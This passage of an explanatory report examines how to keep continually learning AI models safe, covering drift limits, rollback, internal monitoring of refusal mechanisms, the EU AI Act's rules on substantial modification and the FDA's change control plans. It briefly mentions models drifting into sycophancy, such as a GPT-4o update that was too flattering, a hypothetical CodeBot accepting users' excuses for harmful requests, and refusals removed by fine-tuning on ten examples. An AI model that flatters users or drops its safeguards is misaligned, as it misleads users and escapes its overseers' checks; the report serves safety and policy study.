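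Developers could design systems to avoid these problems. They could use a contractive update rule, which makes copies that start out slightly different become more alike as they learn from the same data. They could also stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or have software pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These measures would be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that market pressure would lead every developer to adopt them.

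### Is a new kind of evaluation necessary?

One objection the proposal answers is that developers already filter harmful outputs. Filters will still help with plainly harmful text, but they may miss new abilities and tendencies, or catch them too late. For example, a malware filter would not detect that CodeBot had become too willing to accept a user's excuse.

Another objection is that testers already attack and fine-tune models before release to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but point out that these tests don't account for what the system will learn in a particular deployment. That is a fair reply, although a tester could already fine-tune a model on realistic user data, which would be a simple form of trajectory testing.

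Online learning researchers have traditionally tested a system after each new task. This works when the tasks are few and well defined, but not for a general assistant with a separate learning history for every user.

One possible objection is that nobody can fully test today's agents anyway, because users build new software around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this and think their methods would help there too. A more serious objection is that no general-purpose learner can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. They reply only that this may be true and that nobody will know without experiments. Their paper reports no sandbox results, so it is still unclear whether the approach would work.

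### What each safeguard costs and guarantees

A developer could combine several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gated checkpoints: test each new version before releasing it | Tests for every update, and a delay before users benefit | The usual test result, for that version only |
| Drift limit: stop or retest when the model has moved too far from the tested version | Regular comparison of two models, and some lost learning | A ceiling on how much worse the model has become, for the kinds of request compared |
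| Rollback: restore an earlier version | Storage, and the loss of everything learned since | A return to known weights once someone has noticed a fault |
| Internal monitoring: check that the parts of the model behind safe behaviour still work | Research that nobody has finished | Nothing yet, though it might give early warning |

Requiring each updated model to pass safety tests before deployment lets developers use test results to predict the deployed model's behavior, as they do in ordinary testing. This requirement suits batch updates much better than online learning, and frequent updates leave less time for each test.

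A drift limit should measure the change in the model's answers rather than the size of the weight change, since a single small step was enough to ruin the fragile models. Total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities that the tested and current models give to any set of answers. If this distance is at most 0.5% on dangerous requests, the failure rate on those requests cannot have risen by more than 0.5 percentage points. A model that failed on at most 0.1% of them when tested now fails on at most 0.6%.

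The KL divergence, which predicted forgetting well in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, gives a similar guarantee through Pinsker's inequality:

*d* ≤ √(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.01 allows the failure rate to rise by as much as seven percentage points. To keep the rise below half a point, the limit on divergence would have to be 0.00005. A developer could apply such a strict limit to dangerous requests and still let the model change a good deal on ordinary requests. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the developer didn't compare.

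Keeping old versions for rollback takes little storage. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of checkpoints at five-hour intervals would fill about 25 terabytes. Noticing the fault is harder. OpenAI took about two days to see that its GPT-4o update was too flattering, and in that time a developer with a five-hour cycle would release nine or ten more versions. Rollback also can't recover a leaked file or repair insecure code that users have already installed.

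Barez suggests that regulators require logs of what a model learned from use. The logs would help investigators work out whether the original training or later learning caused an accident, and how far to roll the model back. He also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and letting only another part learn. That separation would be incomplete if the stable part still received changed signals from the part that learns.

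Internal monitoring could eventually take less work than testing. If researchers knew that, say, 50 features inside a model produced its refusals, a program could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself. Monitoring might also catch a refusal mechanism decaying before the model's behaviour visibly changed. Because this monitoring examines the weights, the theorem about black-box tests does not rule it out. But researchers have no mature way to follow a feature as a model learns, and a model can keep a mechanism but fail to use it when it should.

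Gates and rollback are practical now for a product with one shared model and batch updates. A system that learns separately for each of a million users would have to rely much more on drift limits and automatic monitoring, which are less developed.

### What the EU lets a high-risk system learn

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" uses. These include hiring, education, law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

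Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" makes an AI system a new system that needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains the definition in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it also affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

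Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment. According to the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the provider must also have included them in the technical documentation. The Act therefore allows online learning without new approval, within limits the provider has already assessed.

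Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its assessment might state that the company will retrain the software every month on new applications, that accuracy will stay above 90%, and that selection rates for men and women will stay within three percentage points of each other. Monthly updates inside those limits would need no new assessment. An update that widened the gap to five points could count as a substantial modification, and so could a new feature that judged applicants from videos.

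The provider decides how broad to make the original plan. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because a broad plan means more work at the start and fewer assessments later. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where a routine update ends and a substantial modification begins. CERRE suggests lists of examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. (Its project received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in clear and lenient rules.)

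Assessing each system separately can miss problems in how they work together. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The risk system's provider retrains it, as the approved plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives different scores from those its maker tested it with, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

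Article 15(4) adds that if a system continues to learn, its provider must design it to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. In the hiring example, software that rejected older applicants would receive little evidence that they could do the job, and retraining might strengthen the bias. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, partly because some continue to learn, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

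These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those in regulated products by 2 August 2028, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The first deadline was originally 2 August 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

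### General-purpose models have no approval to renew

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had duties since August 2025, including documentation, but they do not have to pass a conformity assessment before release. CERRE points out that this leaves no assessed version to compare a changed model with when deciding whether the modification is substantial. CodeBot would probably come under the rules for general-purpose models, because coding is not among the listed high-risk uses.

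A model legally remains the same model however often its original developer retrains it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that all later training by or for the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A developer that released 1,750 checkpoints in a year would still have one model. It would have to keep its documentation up to date, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

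Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company that further trained all its weights would need more than about five trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Even then, its duties mostly cover only the modification. But if the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

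A compute threshold is easy to check and spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which took far less than a third of the compute used to train it. If a company used the altered model to rank job applicants, that use would bring it under the high-risk rules once they take effect.

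### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can choose to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that manufacturers describe each planned change, explain how they will develop, test and introduce it, and assess the benefits and risks. In a webinar on the previous version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said the risk assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the changes.

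The FDA's December 2024 version explicitly covered both changes that software makes automatically, which it called "continuous learning", and changes that need human approval. In the webinar, officials advised manufacturers to set clear limits on automatic updates and asked them to state whether a change would apply to every device or only to some. A plan could therefore allow a device to learn separately at each hospital, if the FDA accepted the safeguards.

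One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it correctly leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. The manufacturer retrains the system by the approved method, makes it 20% faster and finds no loss of accuracy, so it can release the update at once. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

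A change has to be in the plan, follow the approved method and meet the approved targets. If a retrained model missed its accuracy target, the manufacturer could not use the plan to release it and would probably need a new application. Changes also generally have to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends that the public information about a device describe each change and the device's current performance, so that doctors know what they are using.

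Like the EU's rule for high-risk systems, the FDA's plan works best when a manufacturer can predict what the system will learn and measure whether it still works. The cancer detector has one task and a few agreed measures of success. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. CodeBot's developer could write such a plan for learning the names of new programming libraries, but not for everything that millions of users might teach CodeBot.
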